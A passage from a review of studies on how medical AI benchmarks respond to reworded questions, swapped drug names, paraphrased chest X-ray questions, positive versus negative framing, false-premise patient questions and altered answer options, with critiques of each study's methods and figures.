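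Zhao and Yang do not mention having a clinician check the rewritten questions. This matters because rewording can make a question harder to match to its options. In one of their examples, a MedQA question describes a patient with lupus and a blood clot, and the correct option depends on blood test results. The software replaced "prothrombin time" and "platelets" with common terms, which made the match harder. Llama and Mistral switched from the right answer to a wrong one, while the other two models kept the right answer.

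This kind of rewriting also only roughly imitates how patients write. A patient would rarely report a prothrombin time under any name, and would probably leave out much of a vignette's content. For PubMedQA, the software changed the question but left the abstract in professional language. The experiment is therefore better evidence about vocabulary than about patients' questions in general.

### Brand and generic drug names

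Patients often say "Tylenol" where a textbook says "acetaminophen". *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces RABBITS, a test set made by swapping brand and generic names in MedQA and MedMCQA questions. The researchers used annotations from physicians, which gives this experiment a firmer check than most that the questions kept their meaning. Performance fell by 1% to 10% across the open and commercial models they tested. They also found the benchmarks' test questions in widely used training datasets and suggest contamination as a possible cause of the drop.

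Later work points to another possible cause. Many generic names have an ending that indicates the drug's class, such as -olol for beta blockers, which slow the heart. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) describes tests of Olmo 3, a model with publicly available training data. For 51–59% of the drugs, the researchers found little sign of drug-specific knowledge in the model. For another 12–18%, the model appeared to rely on part of the name. A model that relies on the -olol in "metoprolol" loses that clue when a question uses the brand name Lopressor.

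Invented drug names can also mislead models. *What's in a Name?* (2026) annotated 70 responses in which models had treated an invented drug as real. In 79% of them, at least some of the information belonged to a real drug, often one with a similar name. The sample included only responses that had already gone wrong, so this figure does not show how often models make the mistake.

Later studies have reused the RABBITS list of 550 drugs for other purposes. *When helpfulness backfires*, for example, used it to test whether models comply with illogical requests about drugs they appear to know. These studies don't measure how much accuracy falls when a drug name is swapped in an exam question, so the range of 1% to 10% applies only to models available in 2024.

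### Reworded questions about chest X-rays

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) is a much larger test of paraphrase that uses images. It contains 26,850 questions about 9,785 chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston, Valencia and Hanoi. Most of the questions ask whether a finding is present. Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, answered each question and its paraphrases about the same image.

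Sadanandan and Behzadan produced the paraphrases in three steps:

1. GPT-4 wrote five or six versions of each question.
2. GPT-5 mini compared each version with the original. It kept the version only if both would have the same yes-or-no answer for every possible chest X-ray.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 500 of the pairs independently and agreed with GPT-5 mini on 458 of them (91.6%).

After filtering, 92,856 paraphrases remained. The filter removed 93.3% of the paraphrases that used negation, because questions such as "Is there fluid?" and "Is fluid absent?" have opposite answers. The two judges disagreed on 8.4% of the sample, about as large as many of the flip rates in the study, so faulty paraphrases could account for some of the flips. SAIL Lab, the University of New Haven group that maintains the benchmark, has since added a clinician audit of 1,200 pairs, but it does not report the result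 on its leaderboard.

On the Boston images, flip rates ranged from 3.3% for a version of Google's MedGemma 4B fine-tuned with LoRA to 36.8% for RadFM, a model from 2023. These figures count each paraphrase separately. Elsewhere, the paper defines the flip rate as the share of questions on which at least one paraphrase changes the answer, which gives higher numbers. MedGemma 4B has a rate of 13.1% on the Valencia images in the main results and 42.4% in a later experiment. The different counting methods could explain most of that gap, since four paraphrases that each had an independent 13.1% chance of changing the answer would give a 43% chance of at least one flip.

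SAIL Lab's leaderboard, last updated on 16 August 2026, includes newer models, which answered only the 500 hardest questions from each hospital dataset. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which the answer changed.

| Model and setting | Boston | Valencia | Hanoi | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, low reasoning | 6.8 | 3.1 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning | 11.2 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
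| Claude Opus 5, thinking off | 9.3 | 5.8 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, adaptive thinking | 7.9 | 7.6 | 13.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 8.9 | 3.8 | 17.7 | 9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, default | 5.2 | 11.8 | 16.2 | 11.1 |

Newer and larger models were not reliably more consistent. GPT-5 mini changed its answer less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and extra thinking did not make Claude Opus 5 more consistent. The ranking also depended on the images, since Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer least often on the Boston set and most often on the Valencia set. Models would probably change their answers less often on ordinary questions, because the paper selected its hardest questions by how often models had changed their answers on them.

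These numbers also depend heavily on the version of the test. In the April paper, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 22.8% of its hardest Boston pairs, compared with 5.2% in August. MedGemma 4B was more consistent than the larger MedGemma 27B on the full Boston set in April but less consistent in August. The leaderboard uses a smaller set with only yes-or-no questions, which may explain some of the changes. Comparisons within one table are therefore safer than comparisons between the two versions.

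### Synonyms or sentence structure

Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared types of rewording. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", flipped the answer in 6–8% of cases. Changing the sentence structure did so in 10–15%. The highest rates, 25–35%, came from changing how a question asks whether a finding is present, such as from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?"

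Those last two questions differ slightly in meaning. A radiologist who sees a faint, ambiguous shadow might say that there is some sign of pneumonia, but not that there is pneumonia. Some of the flips in this group may therefore be reasonable.

The formality of a question also affects MedGemma 4B's answers. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many distinct features, Sadanandan and Behzadan found a feature that was highly active for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and barely active for "Big heart?" Formal wording pushed the model towards "no" and casual wording towards "yes". Cancelling the change in this feature between two wordings reversed only 23 of 158 flips (15%). Rewriting every question as "Is X present in this chest radiograph?" was simpler and lowered the flip rate from 15.6% to 12.4%, but it also lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

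Two text-only studies reached opposite conclusions about whether synonyms or changes to sentence structure harm performance more. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3, BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT on 100 MedMCQA questions for each type of change, and found that structural changes did more harm. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that synonyms did more harm. They used AMEGA, a medical test with 135 open questions about 20 clinical cases, in which a language model grades the answers against physicians' criteria, and MMLU, a general multiple-choice test with almost 16,000 questions.

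| Test | Effect of synonyms | Effect of structure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSF-Med | 6–8 | 10–15 | Percentage of answers that flipped |
| MedMCQA | 2.9 | 5.2 | Points lost in "response rate" |
| AMEGA | 1.25 | 0.54 | Points lost out of 50 |
| MMLU | 7.7 | 1.6 | Accuracy drop in percentage points |

Alkaeed's results are the least reliable of these. The paper's conclusion describes a fall in accuracy from 98–99% to 94–95%, but those figures are response rates, which the paper defines as the share of valid responses. They would be implausibly high as accuracy scores, since the best model of BioBERT's generation scored 47% in the original MedMCQA experiments. It is also unclear how BioBERT and ClinicalBERT produced written replies without further training, because both models were designed to represent text, not to generate it.

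The rewording in that study is also questionable. Software chose the replacements using similarity scores, and one example replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". The procedure for changing sentence structure also swaps terms for related ones, so it does not test structure alone. Alkaeed acknowledges that similarity scores can miss clinically important differences such as negation.

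Kostić and colleagues separated the two types more cleanly. They instructed Llama 3.3 70B either to replace words with synonyms or to make a specific grammatical change, such as turning an active sentence passive. But the synonym replacements sometimes damaged the question. In an MMLU item about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", which is not the name of his theory. Many such cases probably contributed to the 7.7-point drop on MMLU.

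Synonyms had a small effect on the medical questions, statistically significant for only nine of the 23 models. Larger models tended to lose fewer points. The smallest, with 270 million parameters, lost 4.0 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 0.1. GPT-5 mini was an exception, losing 2.1.

Differences in how much the studies reworded questions probably explain much of the disagreement. PSF-Med usually replaces the term for one finding in a short question with a synonym, whereas Kostić and colleagues replaced words throughout a question and its options. PSF-Med gives the best evidence on short clinical questions because it has far more pairs than Alkaeed's study and a stricter filter than either other study.

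### Consistent answers that ignore the image

The leaderboard excludes a result from a model's average if the model answered "yes" to more than 98% of the original questions, since a model that always answers "yes" never flips. This rule removed two flip rates of 0.8%, one for LLaVA-Rad on the Valencia images and one for MedGemma 1.5 4B on the Hanoi images.

A model can also give consistent answers that are wrong. In the April paper, GPT-5 mini changed its answer on only 8.7% of the hardest Valencia pairs but got just 5.6% of the questions right. Random guessing would get about half of yes-or-no questions right, so unless the answer key was faulty, the model must have systematically favoured the wrong answer.

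Sadanandan and Behzadan checked whether three models used the images at all. They asked 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present, first with the correct X-ray, then with a plain grey image, then with another patient's X-ray. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that changed, alongside the rate for paraphrases.

| What the researchers changed | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B | CheXagent |
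|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | 18.2 | 9.4 | 28.1 |
| X-ray replaced by a grey image | 33.6 | 15.0 | 28.8 |
| X-ray replaced by another patient's | 30.8 | 19.6 | 26.4 |

MedGemma 27B was the most consistent on paraphrases and the least affected by removing the image. This suggests that some of its consistency came from relying on the text alone. If a model answers "no" to most questions about pneumothorax whatever the image shows, rewording those questions will rarely change its answer.

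The image checks do not show how often a model should have changed its answer. If two patients both have clear lungs, a model that uses both X-rays properly will still answer "no" twice. Three models also provide little evidence of a general trade-off between consistency and use of the image. CheXagent's answers flipped most often but depended on the image less than MedGemma 4B's did.

### Changing the facts instead of the wording

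A text-only model could likewise give stable answers without identifying the facts that support them. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with counterfactuals, versions of a case with some fact changed. They used 150 MedQA questions and six models: GPT-4o mini, GLM-4.7 Flash, MiniMax M2.5, MedGemma 27B, OpenBioLLM 8B and a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek.

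After a model had answered a question, the researchers picked a different option as the target. The model then had to make the smallest realistic change to the vignette that would make the target correct, and answer the new version. One question asks for the first dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for a patient who weighs 50 kg. The original calculation is:

60 mL/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/mL = 1,500 units

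MedGemma 27B correctly doubled the patient's weight to 100 kg to reach the target of 3,000 units. In another case, GPT-4o mini had to change a vignette about Crohn's disease, a bowel inflammation, to make a different tissue finding the best answer. It changed the patient from a man to a woman, which did not affect the answer.

Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) produced a valid counterfactual. In 385 of the failures, the change was plausible but the model's answer stayed the same. MedGemma 27B did best, producing valid counterfactuals in 63.3% of attempts and answering 87.1% of the original questions correctly. The DeepSeek model answered 81.6% of the original questions correctly but produced valid counterfactuals in only 10.0% of attempts.

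These low rates partly reflect the difficulty of the task. The researchers took the first option that differed from the model's answer, and in some questions no small change could make that option correct. Writing a new case also takes more skill than recognising that a fact has changed. Language models, mainly GPT-4o mini, judged the results, and no clinician checked their judgements.

The same study added a description of the patient's race and sex to each vignette, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". Answers changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). The rates for individual models are higher, from 16.0% to 59.3%, probably because they count a question if any of the six descriptions changed the answer.

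The 20.3% does not cleanly measure demographic bias or sensitivity to wording, because the added text sometimes contradicted the case. For example, the added text introduced a 45-year-old white man at the start of a vignette about a 25-year-old woman. The researchers also ran the models at a setting that allows random variation, and did not subtract the changes that would occur if they repeated the same question.

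### Average accuracy and individual answers

Taken together, these studies seem to show that rewording barely affects average accuracy but changes many individual answers. Both can be true when gains offset losses. However, a very accurate model has few wrong answers to correct, which limits how many of its answers can change while its accuracy stays the same:

flip rate ≤ accuracy drop + 2 × (100% − original accuracy)

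A model that scores 60% could change up to 80% of its answers without losing accuracy. A model that scores 96% could change at most 8%, and if it changed 20%, its accuracy would fall by at least 12 points. If the best models' MedQA scores hold steady, then few of their answers can have changed. On harder questions, many more answers could change without lowering the score.

There is little direct evidence for the pattern. The F1 changes that Bhattarai and colleagues report average close to zero, but F1 here scores whole sets of questions, not individual answers. The main PSF-Med results give flip rates but do not compare accuracy before and after rewording. A 10% flip rate on yes-or-no questions is consistent with anything from a 10-point loss in accuracy to a 10-point gain.

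Zhao and Yang measured both quantities on the same questions. With lay wording, GPT-4.1 nano's overall accuracy stayed at 66.0%, losing two points on PubMedQA and gaining one on each of the other two sets. At least four of its 300 answers must have changed, which is too few to show widespread instability. False claims changed about 19.5% of the same model's answers and lowered its accuracy by 8 points.

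In Kostić and colleagues' MMLU results, however, accuracy clearly fell when synonyms replaced words in both the questions and the options. The claim that accuracy holds steady applies best to light rewording, and it may depend on key terms staying unchanged.

It is also unclear how many of the newest models' flips the rewording caused, because the PSF-Med leaderboard accepts results produced with developers' default settings and has no baseline for how often answers flip when the same question is repeated.

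## Asking whether a treatment works or does not work

The way patients phrase a question often shows what answer they expect. Someone who has heard good reports of a treatment may ask whether it works, while someone who has heard bad ones may ask whether it doesn't. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference, called framing, changes the conclusions language models draw from the same evidence. They also gave each model the same question twice, a baseline that many studies of rewording lack.

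The study covered eight models released between late 2024 and late 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, two sizes of Qwen3 and two versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, a small model trained for medical reasoning.

### Building the question pairs

The evidence came from Cochrane reviews, which are known for summarising clinical trials rigorously. Yun and colleagues started with 4,500 reviews and kept 629 for which they had the abstract of every trial, about five per review. In an ordinary RAG system, rewording a question can change which documents the search finds. Here, both questions in a pair came with the same genuine abstracts, so neither search differences nor false documents could explain different answers.

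The procedure had five steps:

1. A small Qwen3 model extracted the main treatment and condition from each review, such as caffeine and asthma. It found both in 368 reviews.
2. The researchers inserted these terms into 16 pairs of templates, one positive and one negative in each pair. Twelve pairs were standalone questions and four were successive turns of a conversation. This gave 368 × 16 = 5,888 pairs.
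3. For 363 of the reviews, another Qwen3 model rewrote the terms in plain language. The research team, which included a physician and a health communication expert, checked and often corrected them. Two of the templates then gave another 726 pairs, for a total of 6,614.
4. Each model answered the questions in about 150 words and cited the abstracts it relied on.
5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, read each answer and reported which way it said the evidence pointed.

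The table shows four of the standalone pairs.

| Type | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | How effective is caffeine for asthma? | How ineffective is caffeine for asthma? |
| Efficacy | Does caffeine work for asthma? | Does caffeine not work for asthma? |
| Safety | Is caffeine safe for asthma? | Is caffeine dangerous for asthma? |
| Scientific evidence | Are there scientific studies showing caffeine is good for asthma? | … is harmful for asthma? |

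Others asked about cost or said the user had to decide quickly. Six mentioned an opinion from family, a friend, online testimonials, journal articles, an AI system or a doctor.

The judge answered one fixed question per review. For amantadine, a drug that some people with multiple sclerosis take for fatigue, the question was whether the percentage of patients who improved was higher, lower or the same with the drug compared with a placebo. The judge could also choose "uncertain". A pair of answers agreed if the judge gave both the same label.

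### Agreement with and without reframing

Averaged across the eight models, two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, and answers to a positive question and its negative counterpart agreed 72.0% of the time. Every model agreed with itself less often when one of the questions was negative.

Yun and colleagues used logistic regression to measure the strength of this effect. The method works with odds, here the number of pairs that agree for each pair that disagrees:

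- Same question twice: 76.2 / 23.8 = 3.20
- Opposite framings: 72.0 / 28.0 = 2.57
- Odds ratio: 2.57 / 3.20 = 0.80

The regression coefficient, −0.219, is the natural logarithm of this ratio; zero would mean that framing made no difference. The odds of agreement were therefore about 20% lower with opposite framings, but the agreement rate fell by only 4.2 percentage points.

The standard error of 0.015 implies an odds ratio between about 0.78 and 0.83. The regression treats every pair as independent, but all eight models answered many questions about the same 368 reviews, so that range is too narrow. Even if the true standard error were three times as large, chance would be unlikely to explain the effect.

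Most of the disagreement was not due to framing. The model's answers disagreed in 28 of 100 pairs with opposite framings, but they also disagreed in about 24 of 100 pairs when the model answered the same question twice.

The 24% is itself high, and some of it may come from errors by the judge. On a related test of 216 questions about medical evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right label 66.7% of the time. Yun and colleagues argue that their task is easier, because the judge reads one short answer instead of several abstracts and has four options instead of five. They did not systematically check the judge's labels against human judgements. Random labelling errors would lower agreement in both conditions and make the effect of framing look smaller. But if the judge sometimes misread answers with several negatives, the effect could look larger than it was.

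Repeated runs can agree much more often when answers are easier to score. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models' knowledge of Australian clinical policy and uses a program to score the answers by fixed rules. Two identical runs of one model agreed on 276 of 284 items (97.2%). The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

Framing lowered agreement for every type of question, most with "How effective?" and "How ineffective?" Yun and colleagues suggest that these questions are more vulnerable because the model has to evaluate the evidence itself.

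Simpler comparisons of the texts barely detected the change. Yun and colleagues measured how many citations two answers shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each model, the average overlap was at most 0.04 lower when the two questions had opposite framings than when the same question was repeated. The models evidently relied on much the same trials when they reached different conclusions.

### Longer conversations and plain language

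The conversations had four turns. In the positive version, the user asked how effective the treatment was, reported praise from a friend and from strangers online, asked for confirmation that it was safe, then thanked the model and said they would go ahead "as you recommended". In the negative version, the user reported bad experiences and decided to avoid the treatment.

| Questions | Agreement, same question twice (%) | Agreement, opposite framings (%) | Difference (points) |
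|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone, technical terms | 75.4 | 72.4 | −3.0 |
| Conversations, technical terms | 78.4 | 70.7 | −7.7 |
| Two templates, plain language | 75.5 | 71.9 | −3.6 |

Framing had more than twice as large an effect in conversations (odds ratio 0.67) as in standalone questions (0.85). The effect generally grew from turn to turn, except with GPT-5.1 and the 8-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-o1.

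Much of the larger gap in conversations comes from a higher baseline. Agreement between opposite framings was only 1.7 points lower in conversations than in standalone questions, while agreement between two positive framings was 3.0 points higher. The baseline is likely higher because two positive conversations push a model's answers in the same direction.

The conversations also change more than the framing, because the user adds secondhand evidence, announces a decision and attributes to the model advice it may never have given. The experiment is good evidence that sustained one-sided pressure affects conclusions, but it does not separate the effect of a longer conversation from that of these claims.

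Yun and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the effect of framing between plainly worded questions and the others (interaction coefficient 0.031, standard error 0.045), although they had expected a stronger effect on the plainly worded ones. The estimate is precise enough to make a doubling of the effect very unlikely.

The result covers only two templates, and the rewriting changed only the names of treatments and conditions. For example, "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" for "uterine carcinosarcoma" became "treatment after surgery" for "womb cancer". The models were also given the technical abstracts, which probably helped them interpret the plain terms. A patient who typed the plain version into an ordinary RAG system might get different documents.

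### Whether the paired questions are equivalent

Yun and colleagues call the questions in each pair semantically equivalent because the templates keep the topic and intent the same, the wording changes as little as possible apart from the framing, and both questions come with the same evidence. If the trials found that a drug works, that finding holds whichever way the patient asks.

The description fits some pairs better than others. "Does caffeine work for asthma?" and "Does caffeine not work for asthma?" ask about the same fact. "How ineffective is caffeine?" presupposes that caffeine works poorly, while "How effective is caffeine?" can be neutral. Similarly, "How short is she?" implies that she is short, but "How tall is she?" does not imply that she is tall. This asymmetry may also explain why the effectiveness questions were the most sensitive to framing. The two questions about scientific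 studies are not equivalent, because trials can show both that a drug relieves symptoms and that it causes harm.

These differences in meaning do not justify changing the reported direction of the evidence, since a model asked how ineffective a drug is can still reply that the trials found it effective. But the differences do make some disagreements between answers harder to interpret. If one answer describes a drug's benefits and the other, asked about danger, describes its side effects, the judge could label them "higher" and "uncertain" although both are correct.

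Yun and colleagues describe the disagreements as contradictory conclusions, but the agreement rate treats a pair of answers labeled "higher" and "uncertain" the same as a pair labeled "higher" and "lower". Suppose a model's answers are labeled "higher" 90% of the time and "uncertain" 10% of the time for a positive question, and 80% and 20% for the negative question. Some pairs would then disagree even though no answer was labeled "lower".

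- Same positive question twice: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement
- Opposite framings: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% agreement

Agreement falls by 8 points, although no answer says that the treatment makes patients worse. The negative wording has made the model's answers more hesitant, which could still matter to a patient but is less serious than a reversal. Asking the negative question twice would have shown whether negative questions produce more variable answers.

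Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *FramingQA*, avoided the problem of equivalence by giving every version of a question its own correct answer. If a patient has myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, the correct answer is yes to "Is this myocarditis?" and no to "This is not myocarditis, correct?" They tested nine open models from 2024 and 2025, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, on cases from law, finance and medicine. The 100 medical cases came from published reports, and the paper's scores combine the three fields.

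On multiple-choice questions, the models averaged 55–62% with neutral wording. They scored 70–90% when the question suggested the correct option and 48–62% when it suggested a wrong one. Suggesting a wrong option lowered the score for seven of the nine models. These effects are much larger than those Yun and colleagues found, but Kim and colleagues tested mostly smaller models and allowed only a very short answer, with no room for reasoning.

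No model got every yes-or-no version of any case right. This is unsurprising because each case had about 63 versions and the models averaged only 52–61% on them, little better than guessing.

### Questions that contain a false assumption

The question "How ineffective is this drug?" assumes that the drug is ineffective, which trials may have shown to be false. In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied questions whose assumptions physicians had judged to be false. In one example, a patient who was diagnosed with breast cancer five years ago and had chemotherapy still has severe knee pain and asks, "When will this chemotherapy pain end?" A good answer should include the possibility that the pain has another cause. The researchers rejected a version that asked whether the pain was related to the chemotherapy, because it no longer assumed the cause.

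The idea came from a smaller test in which three cancer specialists rated answers to 25 questions from patients and their families. GPT-4 Turbo's answers averaged 4.13 out of 5, and those from licensed social workers averaged 3.20. But the specialists noticed that the models often answered questions without correcting the mistakes in them.

Zhu and colleagues then collected 994 myths about cancer treatment. For each myth, a model wrote three questions that assumed something false, and the same model answered them. GPT-4o scored each answer 1 if it fully corrected the assumption, 0 if it partly corrected it and −1 if it gave no indication that the assumption was false. The researchers kept the questions whose answers scored −1. They ran this process separately with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced nearly 1,700 questions. Physicians reviewed 888 of them and approved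 585.

The main measure is the share of questions on which a model fully corrected the assumption.

| Model | Fully corrected (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5.8 |

The top three models, all from 2025, were added to the study later. For 316 of the 585 questions, none of the 17 models fully corrected the assumption. MDAgents, a system in which copies of GPT-4o play doctors who discuss the case, corrected only 2.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that role-play encourages the models to continue from the patient's premise instead of examining it.

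The researchers kept only questions that one of three models had already failed, so these figures do not estimate how often models miss false assumptions in ordinary use. The selection also exaggerates progress over GPT-4o, one of those three. GPT-4 Turbo was not used to choose the questions, so it is a fairer comparison for GPT-5, and the improvement from 15.4% to 42.1% is still large.

The scoring standard is strict. In one question, the family of a man with melanoma, a skin cancer, plan regular skin checks and ask how often he needs them. An answer that gives only sound advice on skin checks would fail, because to score 1 it must point out that melanoma can also develop in the eyes or internal organs. The scores from the judge, GPT-4o, seem reliable. It agreed with human annotators on all 76 sampled questions about whether an answer had fully corrected the assumption.

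Real patients make similar mistakes, even in questions not selected for difficulty. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum to which clinicians had responded by correcting the patient's assumption instead of answering the question as asked. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and three open models, and scored separately whether each reply addressed the assumption and whether it accepted the assumption anyway.

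The two often occurred together. In one case, based on a real post, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin for diabetes has a red toe and asks how to remove a splinter. She needs urgent care in person, because infections in diabetic feet can spread quickly. GPT-5's reply included a warning not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, followed by instructions for removing it. A test that checked only for a warning would have counted this reply as a success.

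### The cost of more suspicious models

A model instructed to look for false assumptions may find them where there are none. To measure this, *Cancer-Myth* (2026), the later version of the study, includes 150 questions that language models had flagged as containing a false assumption but physicians had judged to contain none. In one, the parents of a three-year-old with an eye cancer ask how to prepare him for surgery to remove the eye. The family is already planning the operation, so a reply that questioned the need for it would be unhelpful.

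Zhu and colleagues tried two remedies. They used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that work best, to write cautionary instructions for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For MDAgents, they added another agent to watch for false assumptions.

| Model and method | False assumption corrected (%) | Handled correctly when there was none (%) | MedQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
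| GPT-4o | 12 | 88 | 70 |
| GPT-4o with GEPA | 68 | 59 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 96 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with GEPA | 88 | 68 | 85 |
| MDAgents | 2 | 90 | 89 |
| MDAgents with monitor | 81 | 35 | 86 |

With the new instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47 points higher on questions with a false assumption and 28 points lower on questions without one. If both kinds of error matter equally, the instructions help only when more than 28 / (47 + 28) = 37% of questions contain a false assumption. The true share is probably far lower. Sambara and colleagues found their 1,103 cases among 33,090 forum posts, or about 3%, although their filters will have missed or excluded some.

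This calculation probably overstates the harm, because the 150 questions had already misled language models once and most ordinary questions would be easier. A missed assumption can also do more damage than an unnecessary correction, for example if a patient gives up on a treatable cancer. But the instructions also lowered Gemini's MedQA score by 7 points, and those questions had not been selected for misleading models.

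## Changing the answer options of exam questions

A multiple-choice question includes the right answer in a short list, so a model can compare the options, rule some out, or recognise the correct one from its training. To find out how much high exam scores depend on this help, researchers have changed the options while keeping the question the same. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

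### Removing the correct option

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions, and the researchers kept the 68 in which the new option was the right answer.

Their published example has "Reassurance" as its original answer. Another MedQA question with that answer, or possibly the same one, shows how the change works. A three-week-old boy's left forefoot turns inward. His heel is in a neutral position, and the foot straightens when the doctor tickles its outer edge. The question asks for the best next step:

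- (A) Foot abduction brace
- (B) Arthrodesis of the forefoot (surgical fusion of its joints)
- (C) Reassurance
- (D) Tarsometatarsal capsulotomy (surgery to loosen joints in the middle of the foot)

The boy has a flexible form of metatarsus adductus, which usually corrects itself, so the doctor only needs to reassure his parents. The brace is a treatment for clubfoot, in which the heel also turns inward. If "None of the other answers" replaces option C, a model that has worked out that the foot needs no treatment can still reject the other three options, but one that merely associates babies' feet that turn inward with braces will probably choose the brace.

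Bedi and colleagues tested six models and asked each to reason step by step. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of them.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |

The other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, had drops of 26.5, 33.8 and 36.8 points, but the paper's text and table differ on which model had which drop. The limits of the confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/74, not 1/68, so the intervals seem to come from a different version of the test set. This matters little for the large drops, but it could matter for DeepSeek-R1's, which is a net loss of only six questions.

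DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which had the smallest drops, are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning stays the same after the change, so a model that truly reasons should keep its score. But the altered question is somewhat harder, because a model must be confident enough that the brace is wrong to choose an option that names no treatment, whereas in the original it only has to judge that reassurance is better than a brace. Even a model that reasons well might therefore lose some points. The study also has no control that replaces a wrong option with "None of the other answers" to show whether models tend to avoid that option in general.

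### Seven versions of each question

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, made a similar change on a much larger scale and compared it with other changes. They used 1,259 questions from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA and 895 from the medical parts of MMLU. Each question had seven versions:

1. The original.
2. The correct option moves to position D, where it appears least often in MedQA and MedMCQA.
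3. The options have no letters, and the model must write out its choice.
4. Roman numerals replace the letters.
5. The model must pick the three wrong options, a reversal that some automated attack programs also use.
6. "None of the provided options" replaces the correct option.
7. The model sees no options and answers in its own words.

They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of them, averaged over the three sources of questions.

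| Version | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6 | 88.9 | 82.4 | 55.6 | 64.6 |
| Correct option at D | 90.1 | 88.3 | 83.9 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
| No letters | 89.3 | 86.0 | 81.1 | 53.5 | 60.1 |
| Roman numerals | 80.8 | 89.0 | 83.0 | 56.0 | 63.5 |
| Pick the wrong options | 90.1 | 82.2 | 73.8 | 39.6 | 40.7 |
| "None" is correct | 64.1 | 55.2 | 42.0 | 15.0 | 5.9 |
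| No options | 85.8 | 84.6 | 79.9 | 67.5 | 69.9 |

Moving the correct option or removing the letters lowered the scores of the three larger models by at most 3 points. The order of the options can still affect individual answers. In *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shuffled the options for nine Chinese models and GPT-4 in 2024. The models gave fully consistent answers to 94% of questions on medical knowledge but only 79% of those on safety and ethics. Their accuracy on the knowledge questions was 86%, so they must have repeated some wrong answers in every order.

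Relabeling the answer options with Roman numerals lowered GPT-5 mini's score by almost 10 points and the scores of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models by about 5, but did not lower Gemini's or Llama's. New labels do not make a question medically harder, so these losses must come from the change in format.

All five large models scored lower when the answer options were removed, but all six small ones scored higher. Other language models graded the free-text answers by matching each one to an option or, if none matched, deciding whether it was still valid. People agreed with 95.5% of a sample of the matches, but a medical expert found only about 81% of the sampled validity decisions fully correct. Generous grading may therefore explain part of the small models' gain.

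Every model's accuracy fell most on the "none" version. MedGemma 4B chose the right option only 5.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Some of these questions may be unsound, because exam questions often ask for the best option and removing it may make the second best a defensible answer. Bedi and colleagues kept only 68 of their 100 altered questions after a clinician checked them, whereas Cocchieri and colleagues used the "none" version of every question in their set.

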